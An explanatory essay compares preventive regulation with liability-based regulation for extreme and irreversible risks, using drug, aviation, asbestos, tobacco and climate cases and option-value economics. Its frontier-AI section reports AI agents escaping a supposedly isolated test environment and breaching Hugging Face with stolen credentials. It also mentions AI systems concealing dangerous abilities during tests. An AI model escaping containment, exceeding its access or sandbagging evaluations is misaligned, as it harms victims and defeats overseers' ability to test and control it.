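# Extreme-risk governance and conventional technology regulation: preventing irreversible failures versus managing harm after it occurs

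## What the two approaches are

Governments regulate dangerous technologies in two broad ways. They attach consequences to harm after it happens, or they set conditions that companies must meet beforehand. California tried both in one week of November 2026. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over a cyberattack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out in July, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 18 November *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, set out proposals to prevent serious harm from AI models by requiring safety testing and letting the state shut down a dangerous model.

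Lawyers and economists call the lawsuit's approach ex post and the proposals' approach ex ante, Latin for "from after" and "from before". Ex ante regulation sets rules that apply before harm occurs, such as licences, required tests and bans. Ex post regulation responds to harm with damages, penalties, recalls and changes to the rules. Some writers instead draw the line at the start of the regulated activity. The AI Now Institute's *Ex post*, a short definition, does this, and its example is a drug company's liability for harm after its drug goes on sale. A rule that makes a company monitor its product after launch is ex post by that definition, but ex ante if harm is the dividing line, because it applies before anyone is hurt. Harm is the better dividing line for risks where the first harm could leave no chance to respond.

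Ex post regulation depends on conditions that usually hold and so are seldom mentioned. Somebody survives to bring a claim, investigators can find the cause, a responsible party can pay, and officials have time to change the rules before the next failure. Extreme risks and irreversible failures undermine these conditions. A risk is extreme, however improbable, if its worst outcome would be too large for any responsible party to repair or pay for. A failure is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state at a feasible cost, or if it leaves nobody able to correct it.

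Irreversible harms and extreme risks overlap but are not the same. A fatal car crash is irreversible, but it is not an extreme risk, because insurers routinely pay claims for such crashes. A dam collapse is an extreme risk because it can cost more than the dam's owner and insurers have, though the state may rebuild the valley within a decade. The hardest cases for regulators are those that are both extreme and irreversible.

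### Three meanings of "irreversible"

The word "irreversible" covers at least three different situations, and each of them disables a different part of ex post regulation.

The most familiar kind of irreversible failure is a permanent loss, such as a death or the extinction of a species. Courts award money to the bereaved as a substitute, and investigators can still learn from the accident how to prevent another. Ordinary regulation can therefore handle permanent losses, as it does with road deaths, provided enough people are unaffected by the accident to compensate victims and learn from it. Human extinction is the limiting case because nobody would remain to do either.

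A failure can also be irreversible because nobody can recall its cause. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes because it knows roughly how many it sold and the number does not grow. A released organism reproduces, and anyone who holds a computer file can easily copy it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described Australian pest-control researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally made a modified mousepox virus with 100% mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice. The virus does not affect humans, but the researchers soon published their work in the open literature, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such knowledge. A trained AI model presents the same problem because it is a file of numbers (its weights), which a developer cannot withdraw once other people have copies.

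A cause of harm that cannot be recalled may do little damage. A garden plant that escapes into the wild, for example, may stay there permanently and affect almost no one. But where the damage is serious, it will continue even if a court fines the company responsible and orders it to stop.

In the remaining sense, a failure is irreversible because nobody has the power to correct it, even if people are alive and resources exist. Examples would be a dictatorship that had eliminated every possible source of opposition, or an AI system that its operators could not switch off. This kind of irreversibility undermines ex post regulation the most, because damages, recalls and new rules all need somebody with the power to impose them. The ability to correct can also shrink without disappearing. A city built around the car, for example, can still change its transport system, but only at great expense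 and over decades.

The release of an engineered pathogen could be irreversible in all three senses if the pathogen killed many people, could not be recalled, and spread far enough to bring down the health services and governments that would have responded. Most failures are irreversible in only one sense, so regulators need to ask which one applies when a failure is called irreversible.

### Why conventional regulation is not simply ex post

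Conventional regulation can be ex ante as well as ex post, so this distinction does not separate it from the governance of extreme risks. A drug company must give a regulator evidence from trials before it may sell a new drug, and an aviation authority must certify an aircraft design before the aircraft carries paying passengers. Both of these ex ante rules have been routine for decades. The drug company also faces liability after the sale, so a single product can fall under both kinds of regulation.

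Conventional regulators draw their rules mainly from past failures that society survived. Inspectors certify an aircraft before it flies, but they check it against requirements that earlier inspectors revised after crashes, and engineers can estimate how often a part fails from the record of a very large number of flights. Regulators of extreme risks have no comparable record of the worst outcome and cannot let it happen in order to collect one. They have to rely on theory, tests, or smaller events that resemble it.

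Any technology raises two separate questions: whether its main controls act before or after harm, and whether society could survive the worst plausible failure and still correct its mistakes.

| | Society survives the worst failure and can correct it | Society may not survive the worst failure, or may lose the ability to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| **Main controls act before harm** | Passenger aircraft: authorities certify each design, using lessons from earlier crashes | Nuclear weapons: states restrict materials and inspect facilities, since no court could sit after an all-out war |
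| **Main controls act after harm** | Household appliances: makers sell most models without individual government approval, then recall them and pay damages if they cause fires | Frontier AI, wherever lawsuits are the main check on it |

The bottom right cell is the most worrying because its controls take effect only after an event that may be too destructive for them to help. People disagree about whether frontier AI belongs there. If its worst failures are no worse than expensive cyberattacks, it belongs in the left column with appliances. The Californian proposals would move it up a row, but the governor has presented them only as a blueprint for legislation, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

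Strictly speaking, the columns classify failures rather than technologies. Bostrom makes this point about nuclear weapons. An all-out war between the United States and Russia might permanently destroy civilisation, whereas a smaller exchange between, say, India and Pakistan would not, though it might destroy the cities most likely to be hit. A technology with a long record of survivable accidents may still be capable of a failure that belongs in the right-hand column, and the accident record would be little help in predicting it.

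### Two early statements of the problem

Much of the later debate goes back to two works, written about twenty years apart by authors with quite different concerns.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy, described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could still change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then, companies have built factories, workers have trained and customers have arranged their lives around the product.

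*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power. Roughly, the dilemma assumes that a technology has distinct early and late phases, that knowledge of its effects arrives mostly in the late phase, and that whoever could control it loses power in between. If any of these assumptions is false for a given technology, the dilemma is less severe. For example, good early tests would weaken the assumption about knowledge, and a design that stays easy to change would weaken the one about power.

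Collingridge put most of his effort into that last possibility. Genus and Stirling, who reviewed his work in 2018, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer corrigible technologies, in which people can find and correct mistakes at a tolerable cost. He recommended keeping several technical options available rather than depending on one (economists call the worth of an open choice its option value), making performance less sensitive to error, and limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He favoured systems composed of many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A badly designed small power station, for example, is easier to replace than one of a handful of giant stations on which a country depends.

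These remedies make trial and error less harmful and quicker, but they depend on there being a next trial. Bostrom's paper deals with risks where there would be none.

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which may be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which may be endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He counts even a conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He calls a risk that is both global and terminal an existential risk, meaning one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

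He argues that trial and error cannot work for this class of risk. The reactive approach is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, but an existential disaster would leave nobody in a position to learn. He also gives reasons to expect that societies will do too little in advance. Human institutions and instincts developed through experience with other dangers, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, and may respond poorly to one that nobody has ever seen. Protection is also a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a share of the benefit, and markets will tend to supply too little. If the welfare of future generations counts, the harm is even greater, by an amount that depends on how far one discounts the future.

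The core of the argument is true almost by definition, but it applies only to existential risks, a much narrower class than extreme risks. No company could compensate for a pandemic that killed fifty million people, but the survivors would learn from it, as survivors did after 1918. Trial and error is therefore possible for disasters of that size, and the objection to it is how many people would die. Even among existential risks, Bostrom allows an exception where people can learn from a milder version of the disaster. Small meteors, for example, strike the Earth often enough for scientists to estimate the chance of a large one. He thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

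Acting in advance also requires foresight, which is often poor. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of self-replicating molecular robots first, above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. Twenty-four years later, those robots are still hypothetical, and people who work on extreme risks give much of their attention to AI and engineered viruses. The ranking may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a government that had built its preventive rules around it would have spent heavily on the wrong risk.

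Bostrom argues that decisions have to rest on the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he still counts the test as a real risk because the people deciding did not know that. He calls this the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious or irreversible damage. He is wary of stronger versions, such as fixed rules about who must prove that a new procedure is safe, which he thinks easily become too simple. He also accepts that preventive action has moral and economic drawbacks. His argument establishes that waiting for the first failure is the wrong method for some risks, but it does not settle how much to spend on any one of them.

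### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and, when its developer connects it to other programs, act on a computer for hours as an "agent". A small number of companies build frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The extreme failures people fear are mainly misuse and loss of control. In misuse, someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon or to attack the computer systems behind hospitals, banks or power grids. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside its authorised limits in a way its operators cannot promptly stop. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Present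 concerns are less exotic. The Governor of California warns in particular about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input, and people could lose track of what the technology is doing as a result.

The July attack gives some idea of what a small loss of control looks like. OpenAI was testing models in an environment it believed was isolated, but its agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Every condition for ex post regulation still held afterwards: the victim was still in business, investigators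 could reconstruct events, and there was a solvent company to sue. Nobody can yet show that the same would be true after a failure of a much more capable system, or safely test whether it would.

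## How conventional regulation learns from harm

Many safety rules began with an accident. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces the pattern back to the nineteenth century, when mining accidents led to workplace safety rules in Europe and the United States, and railway accidents led to mandatory safety equipment. In this cycle, somebody notices harm, investigators find its cause, the responsible party compensates the victims, officials change a rule, and the industry adopts it. Later accidents show whether the new rule worked.

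### What each step needs

People notice harm when it stands out from what normally happens. Ten deaths in a week from one model of gas heater would stand out, but ten extra heart attacks spread across a country would not. Someone also has to see the reports together, because a doctor with one strange case cannot tell whether there are others.

Investigators need evidence that survives the accident and the legal power to obtain it. They also need some independence from the manufacturer and the regulator, because a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit has reason to say little, and a regulator that approved the product may be examining its own mistake.

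Compensation depends on finding a responsible party that can pay. It helps victims, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to fix faults before any rule requires them to.

Changing the rules takes legal authority and political will, and accidents don't reliably create that will. The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2014) argues that a crisis only sometimes leads to new policy, and that surprise, an identifiable victim and a villain each make it more likely. He adds that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society, where people no longer expect one. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses that range from cosmetic measures to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. A new rule after an accident is therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned from it.

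Adoption can be the slowest step. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, over the car industry's opposition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, includes this among several historical cases. It cites a 1984 poll in which 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws, and a federal estimate that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. Many people died because of the delay, but the country could keep debating seat belts during it.

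### Two drug disasters

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors were already using successfully as tablets and powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. Nobody at the company had tested whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required them to. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

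Doctors in Oklahoma noticed that several patients had died soon after taking the same medicine, and the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the solvent as the cause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then traced and recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made. Its legal ground was a technicality. The label was false because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

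The 1938 Act let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. It also let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for trial use with little supervision. Both gaps mattered in the case of thalidomide, which the German company Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, separately linked it to missing or shortened limbs in babies. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany that November, by which time it had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1970 the company agreed to pay 100 million marks to German victims.

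Thalidomide harmed few babies in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence, which delayed its approval. But the company seeking approval had already supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for trial use, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American babies. In October 1962, Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to require companies to wait for the FDA's explicit approval, obtain consent from trial patients, report harmful effects, and prove that a drug worked.

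The last of these requirements had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies' prices and claims since 1959, and the scandal won him votes for a bill that already existed. Reformers also had a bill ready in 1938. A disaster often creates the opportunity to adopt rules proposed by people who were worried beforehand. The 1962 amendments also show that a country can learn from harm that happened mostly in other countries.

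### Aviation and independent investigators

Commercial aviation has perhaps the best record of learning from accidents. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that a passenger's chance of dying per flight boarded fell roughly fortyfold, from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

The crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, show why investigation matters. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of modifications to cover every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up. After the second crash, a British government laboratory put a whole fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, which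 the modifications had not addressed but which designers of later jets could plan for.

Under international standards, the sole purpose of investigating an air crash is now to prevent others, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Congress created the board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1974. The board can only recommend changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. Courts handle compensation separately, and American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages so that witnesses have less reason to withhold information.

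Nobody knows how much investigators contributed to the fall in deaths, because jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines and airlines gained better radar and flight simulators over the same decades. But investigators helped show which improvements were worth requiring. After an airliner flew into a hillside near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board, the Federal Aviation Administration required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The industry also has plenty of evidence to learn from, because it operates tens of millions of flights a year and flight recorders usually survive crashes.

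Even when regulators can learn from an accident, they may respond too late to prevent another. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, investigators soon linked the crash to the plane's flight-control software. Regulators warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after the same software activated. The two crashes killed 346 people.

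### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The best-known defence of this way of learning is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience, the ability to learn from errors and recover in better shape, was usually the better strategy.

Part of his argument is that nobody can list all the dangers of a new technology in advance, so officials who try to prevent harm will guard against the dangers they happen to imagine. If many people try the technology in small ways, some of them will run into the real dangers. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a magazine review of the book, describes these trials as "interrogating the unknown". Some people are harmed, but everyone else learns of the hazard before society has committed itself to a response.

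He also argued that forbidding a trial can itself harm people. According to a summary on Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. A rule that requires today's safest practice also prevents anyone from finding a safer one. In 1937, Massengill's mixture killed about a hundred people, but other forms of sulfanilamide were curing infections that had often been fatal. Banning all new drugs that decade would have prevented the poisonings, but far more people would have died of infections.

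Wildavsky held to his view when it was unpopular. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated 1 April 1979, he responded to the partial meltdown a few days earlier at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He denied that it refuted him, arguing that accidents and mistakes only confirm that risk is part of life. Three Mile Island turned out to fit his argument, because the containment building held even though the reactor was wrecked, and American regulators then tightened operator training. The 1986 Chernobyl accident fit much less well, because it drove more than 300,000 people from their homes, few of whom had agreed to take the risk.

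Wildavsky had already conceded the most important exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, he and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Bostrom could agree with that, so the disagreement is over how many technologies are like this. The answer depends largely on whether people can try a given technology on a scale small enough to learn about its dangers without suffering the worst of them.

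### Five conditions, and what happens without them

Trial and error works when harm is bounded, visible, attributable to a cause, and frequent enough to learn from, and when it spreads more slowly than rules can change. Harm from buildings meets all five conditions. Most fires and collapses visibly damage only one building, and builders have had centuries of them to study. Bommasani and colleagues note that California's building code prescribes even the height of a stair, yet builders still put up new homes every day. Other technologies have not met all five conditions.

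Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, usually appears twenty to fifty years after a person breathes in the fibres. Britain began to control asbestos dust in factories in 1931, after inspectors found scarred lungs among textile workers, but it did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. Somebody who breathed the dust in the final year of legal use could fall ill in the 2040s. When harm is this slow, even a perfect rule cannot prevent the deaths that past exposure will cause over the following decades.

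Tobacco's harm was visible but hard to attribute, because lung cancer in a smoker looks like lung cancer in anyone else. Statistical studies had established the link by the 1950s, and one of them, in 1954, found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on the packet saying that smoking might be hazardous. In 1998, about four decades after the evidence was good, the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at a cost that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

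The harm from climate change is not bounded. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a rule passed after serious damage can limit further warming but cannot quickly undo the damage already done. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body, connected rising carbon dioxide with melting ice caps and rising seas, and Exxon's researchers later projected warming with an accuracy of 63–83%. But in public, the industry emphasized uncertainty. Britain's Stern Review later estimated that inaction could cost 5% of GDP a year, and perhaps as much as 20%, compared with about 1% for cutting emissions. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need independent assessments of risk, because the people who know most may have reasons to keep quiet. They add that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

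Some dangers occur too rarely for people to learn much from them. Electricity companies learn from the gales that bring down their lines every winter, but they have never experienced a solar storm as strong as the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859. A weaker storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in 1989. Engineers learned from it, but they still have to rely on models to estimate what a storm as strong as the one in 1859 would do to a modern grid.

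Finally, harm can develop too quickly for any rule to contain it. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program intended to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. A court convicted him under a 1986 law, but the weaknesses the program had exploited remained. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the chance to build security into the internet had passed once commercial providers and millions of users depended on the existing design. That is slightly harsh, since the government funded a computer emergency response team within weeks, but the team could only deal with attacks and had no power to redesign the network.

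Frontier AI might fail several of these conditions at once, so learning from accidents may not work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with industries whose safety practices developed gradually through accidents. Besides the danger of irreversible harm, the paper notes that AI capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. AI systems might also conceal dangerous abilities during tests, which would make the danger hard to see, and competition could push companies to put speed ahead of safety.

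### Why governments wait even when prevention is cheaper

Governments often react late to dangers that they understand perfectly well, such as floods and hurricanes. One explanation is that voters give them little reason to act early. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They matched the votes with local disaster damage and with two kinds of federal spending over the three years before each election: relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. In simplified form, their model was:

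vote share = *a* + *b*₁ × damage + *b*₂ × relief + *b*₃ × preparedness + *b*₄ × previous vote share

Vote share is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. Damage and spending are logarithms of dollars per person, and *a* takes a different value for each county and each election. The model therefore compares each county with itself as its spending changes, after allowing for national swings.

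Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Its coefficient, *b*₂, was 0.454, which means that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in the county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. The coefficient for preparedness spending, *b*₃, was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A separate calculation estimated what preparedness was worth. When preparedness spending over the two previous four-year election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the current cycle was about 0.105% lower. On average that meant $6.7 million of spending prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences go on working after that, though they wear out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which over four years give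 factors of 1.17 and 1.26:

total value of $1 = $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

This figure is imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle saving, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would achieve less if the government chose the best projects first. Still, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

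The word "myopic" in Healy and Malhotra's title may be unfair to voters. When they divided relief into payments to individuals and collective help such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes, so people may simply reward money that reaches them personally. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) also points out that election results do not measure what people want. In its national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

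Both findings can be true. Survey respondents are told which candidate paid for prevention, but in real life a flood defence that works makes no news, so the politician who funded it can expect little credit. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If that is right, better publicity might change politicians' incentives without any change in what voters value.

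These studies concern disasters that Americans see every year, whereas *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) examines catastrophes so rare that nobody alive has experienced one. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they neglect dangers they have no example of, which Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, which he calls mass numbing. And the threat of legal consequences does too little to deter companies from taking risks of this size. The public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects it to worry less than experts about these rare ones.

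Like Bostrom, he thinks the best reason to act in advance is the inability to learn from experience. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because people are uncertain about most new products and can usually learn about them by trying them. But he does not think every imaginable catastrophe deserves an expensive precaution, since a precaution can bring a catastrophic risk of its own.

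## How irreversibility changes the decision

In the 1970s, economists studying projects that destroy natural land had already made an argument related to Wiener's and Bostrom's. If people cannot undo a choice but will soon know more about its consequences, keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that uncertainty about environmental damage in some important cases lowers the net benefit of a development project and justifies restricting it. Claude Henry published much the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect. For example, a government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there in ten years, but if it floods the valley now, it cannot restore it, whatever it later learns about what lived there.

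Analysts commonly replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and chose the option with the higher total. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that he had done this himself. The shortcut ignores anything the government might learn before it has to make its later decision. Fisher's correction uses a model with two periods, in which the uncertainty ends at the start of the second:

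option value = E[max(*D*, *N*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*N*])

*D* is the second-period benefit of developing the land, *N* is the second-period benefit of leaving it alone, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average benefit when people learn the facts before choosing and can pick the better option in each case, while the second is the average benefit when they have to pick one option for all cases. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore extra information.

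This result requires that people learn something by waiting and can still act on what they learn, but it does not require them to dislike risk. Fisher also showed that the same mathematics applies to a firm considering a factory whose cost it could never recover. The firm may do better by waiting a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the units could be billions of dollars. A new technology has a 98% chance of being safe, in which case it yields a benefit of 15 in each of two periods. It has a 2% chance of being unsafe, in which case it yields no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 1,000. A government can allow it now or wait one period, during which researchers find out for certain whether it is safe.

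If the government allows the technology now, the expected benefit is 0.98 × 30 = 29.4 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which leaves 9.4. Never allowing it is worth 0. If the government waits, it loses the first period's benefit but then deploys the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.98 × 15 = 14.7, or 5.3 more than allowing it now. An analyst who compared only allowing it now with never allowing it would miss this option and recommend going ahead.

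The answer changes if one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Deploy now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is permanent, and waiting reveals whether the technology is safe | 29.4 − 20 = 9.4 | 14.7 | Wait |
| Government can withdraw the technology after a loss of 100 | 29.4 − 2 = 27.4 | 14.7 | Deploy |
| Loss is permanent, but waiting teaches nothing | 9.4 | 0 | Deploy |

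Waiting is worth 0 in the last row because the government would face the same 2% risk in the second period, with only one period of benefit to offset it. Deploying then would be worth 14.7 − 20 = −5.3, so a government that waited would never deploy. Delay is therefore worthwhile only where the loss is permanent and somebody uses the time to learn.

Waiting is also the better choice only if the danger is likely enough. It gives up one period's expected benefit and avoids the expected loss, so with these payoffs the chance of danger must be above about 1.5% (15 ÷ 1,015). Above about 2.9% (30 ÷ 1,030), deploying now has a negative expected value, so it would already fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Option value changes the decision only between those two figures.

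Real tests also miss some unsafe technologies. Even if a test never failed a safe one, it would have to catch about 74% of the unsafe ones for waiting to be better than deploying now. That could be hard to achieve for frontier AI, since Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might conceal dangerous abilities during tests.

Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But people discover many dangers only by using a technology, as Wildavsky argued about trial and error. Suppose the government can learn only from a trial at one hundredth of full scale. If the harm shrinks in proportion, the trial risks a loss of 10, and the whole plan is worth about 14.6, almost as much as waiting for free information. If even a small trial could cause the full loss, as with a virus that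 might escape from a laboratory, the plan is worth about −5.2.

The choice in the example is also all-or-nothing. When a government can choose how much of something to allow, irreversibility does not always favour allowing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. People who badly need the benefit now gain little from being able to make better decisions later.

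### When the worst outcomes dominate

The worked example assumes that the government knows both the probability of disaster and the size of the loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that when the government knows neither, the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation.

The argument depends on how quickly probability falls as events become more extreme. Adult heights follow a bell curve, on which it falls so fast that a door-maker can ignore the possibility of a person four metres tall. Statisticians call this a thin tail. In a fat tail, probability falls much more slowly, and ignoring the extremes may be a serious mistake.

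Weitzman showed that not knowing how much outcomes vary can produce a fat tail even if the underlying process has a thin one. People who know the variation exactly can use the bell curve. If they have to estimate it from limited data, they must allow for having underestimated it, which raises the probability they assign to extreme outcomes. Extra data mostly improve their knowledge of ordinary outcomes, because few observations come from the extremes.

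He measured disasters on a scale, *s*, on which each extra unit cuts what people can consume by the same proportion. The probability of a disaster falls as a power of *s*. But the value of one more unit of consumption to the impoverished survivors grows exponentially, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power:

e^(*cs*) ÷ *s*^*m* → ∞ as *s* → ∞

Here *m* is larger when people have more data and prior knowledge, and *c* is positive and reflects how much more people value extra consumption when they are poor. With *c* = 1 and *m* = 10, the result falls to about two millionths at *s* = 10, then rises, passing 1 at about *s* = 36 and 50,000 before *s* = 50. An analyst who saw only the fall might think it safe to stop at *s* = 10. More knowledge delays the rise, but no finite amount prevents it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

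Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost anything today to secure a little more consumption in the future. But the theorem includes physically impossible disasters. With the risk aversion Weitzman considered plausible, *s* = 36 in this illustration means that people consume less than a ten-millionth of what they do now, and everyone would have starved long before that. He therefore set a floor on consumption, linked to the amount people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. The floor is 1% of present consumption if that amount per person is 100 times annual consumption, roughly what studies imply for a single human life, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times.

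With a floor of 1%, the illustration stops at about *s* = 9, where the result is still tiny. But if people know much less, so that *m* is 2 instead of 10, the result at that point is over 100. How much the worst outcomes matter therefore depends on how much people know and where they set the floor.

Weitzman's own climate figures show how uncertain such inputs can be. He averaged 22 studies and took them to imply a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After allowing for gases released by thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these estimates unbelievably crude. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, excluding the effect of the extra gases from soils. More research had made extreme warming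 look less likely but could not rule it out.

The main reply to the dismal theorem is that it depends on losses being able to grow without limit. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used the example of a town deciding how far from an earthquake fault to allow building. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might suggest 100 metres. If planning for rarer earthquakes hardly changes that distance, the town can ignore them. Under the dismal theorem, the safe distance would keep growing as the town planned for rarer earthquakes, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, so no distance would be best.

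Nordhaus showed that fat tails alone do not produce this result. In his simpler model, the expected harm is finite as long as α is less than *k* + 2, where α measures how strongly people dislike very low consumption and *k* measures how quickly such outcomes become improbable. The harm is finite when α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, for example, but infinite when α = 3.5 and *k* = 1. This model is more favorable to his case than Weitzman's because it applies the fat tail to consumption itself instead of to its logarithm. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough for the theorem to apply. That evidence is limited because economic history includes only disasters that left survivors to record them.

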